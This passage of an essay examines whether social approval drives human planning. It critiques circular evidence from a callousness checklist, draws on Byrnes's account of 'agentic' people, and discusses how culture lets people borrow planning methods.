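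However, this evidence is circular. Suppose two men are equally callous, but one is patiently building a business and the other has no plans beyond the weekend. The second man gets a higher score because he has no plans. If researchers found that high scorers plan less, that would be partly because the checklist counts a lack of plans. Leaving out the item on goals wouldn't be enough, because the checklist also scores impulsivity and irresponsibility, and people with those traits tend to plan badly. Researchers would have to select people by their callousness alone and measure planning separately. Assessors often use the checklist in prisons, but callous people who plan well may be better at staying out of prison, so researchers would also have to study people elsewhere.

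A callous man may still crave the admiration of the people he cheats. He would lack compassion but have plenty of the social reward that Schmied thinks makes people plan.

Byrnes's own account of unusually "agentic" people, who readily take the initiative to pursue their goals, partly supports Schmied. Byrnes says a good way to make someone more agentic is to point out agency as a general pattern of behaviour and show that others will approve of it. If he is right, approval can strengthen planning in ordinary people, even if a mind without it would plan for other reasons.

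All the people in these studies also grew up in human culture. Even someone who had never cared about approval would have heard adults talk about next year, seen them save money, and probably used a calendar at school. If such a person planned well, Schmied could say that they had borrowed methods invented by people who did want approval. If they planned badly, the cause might be impulsiveness, anxiety or a poor memory. His imagined animal belongs to a species with weak social reward, so it would have no tradition of planning to copy from its parents and neighbours.
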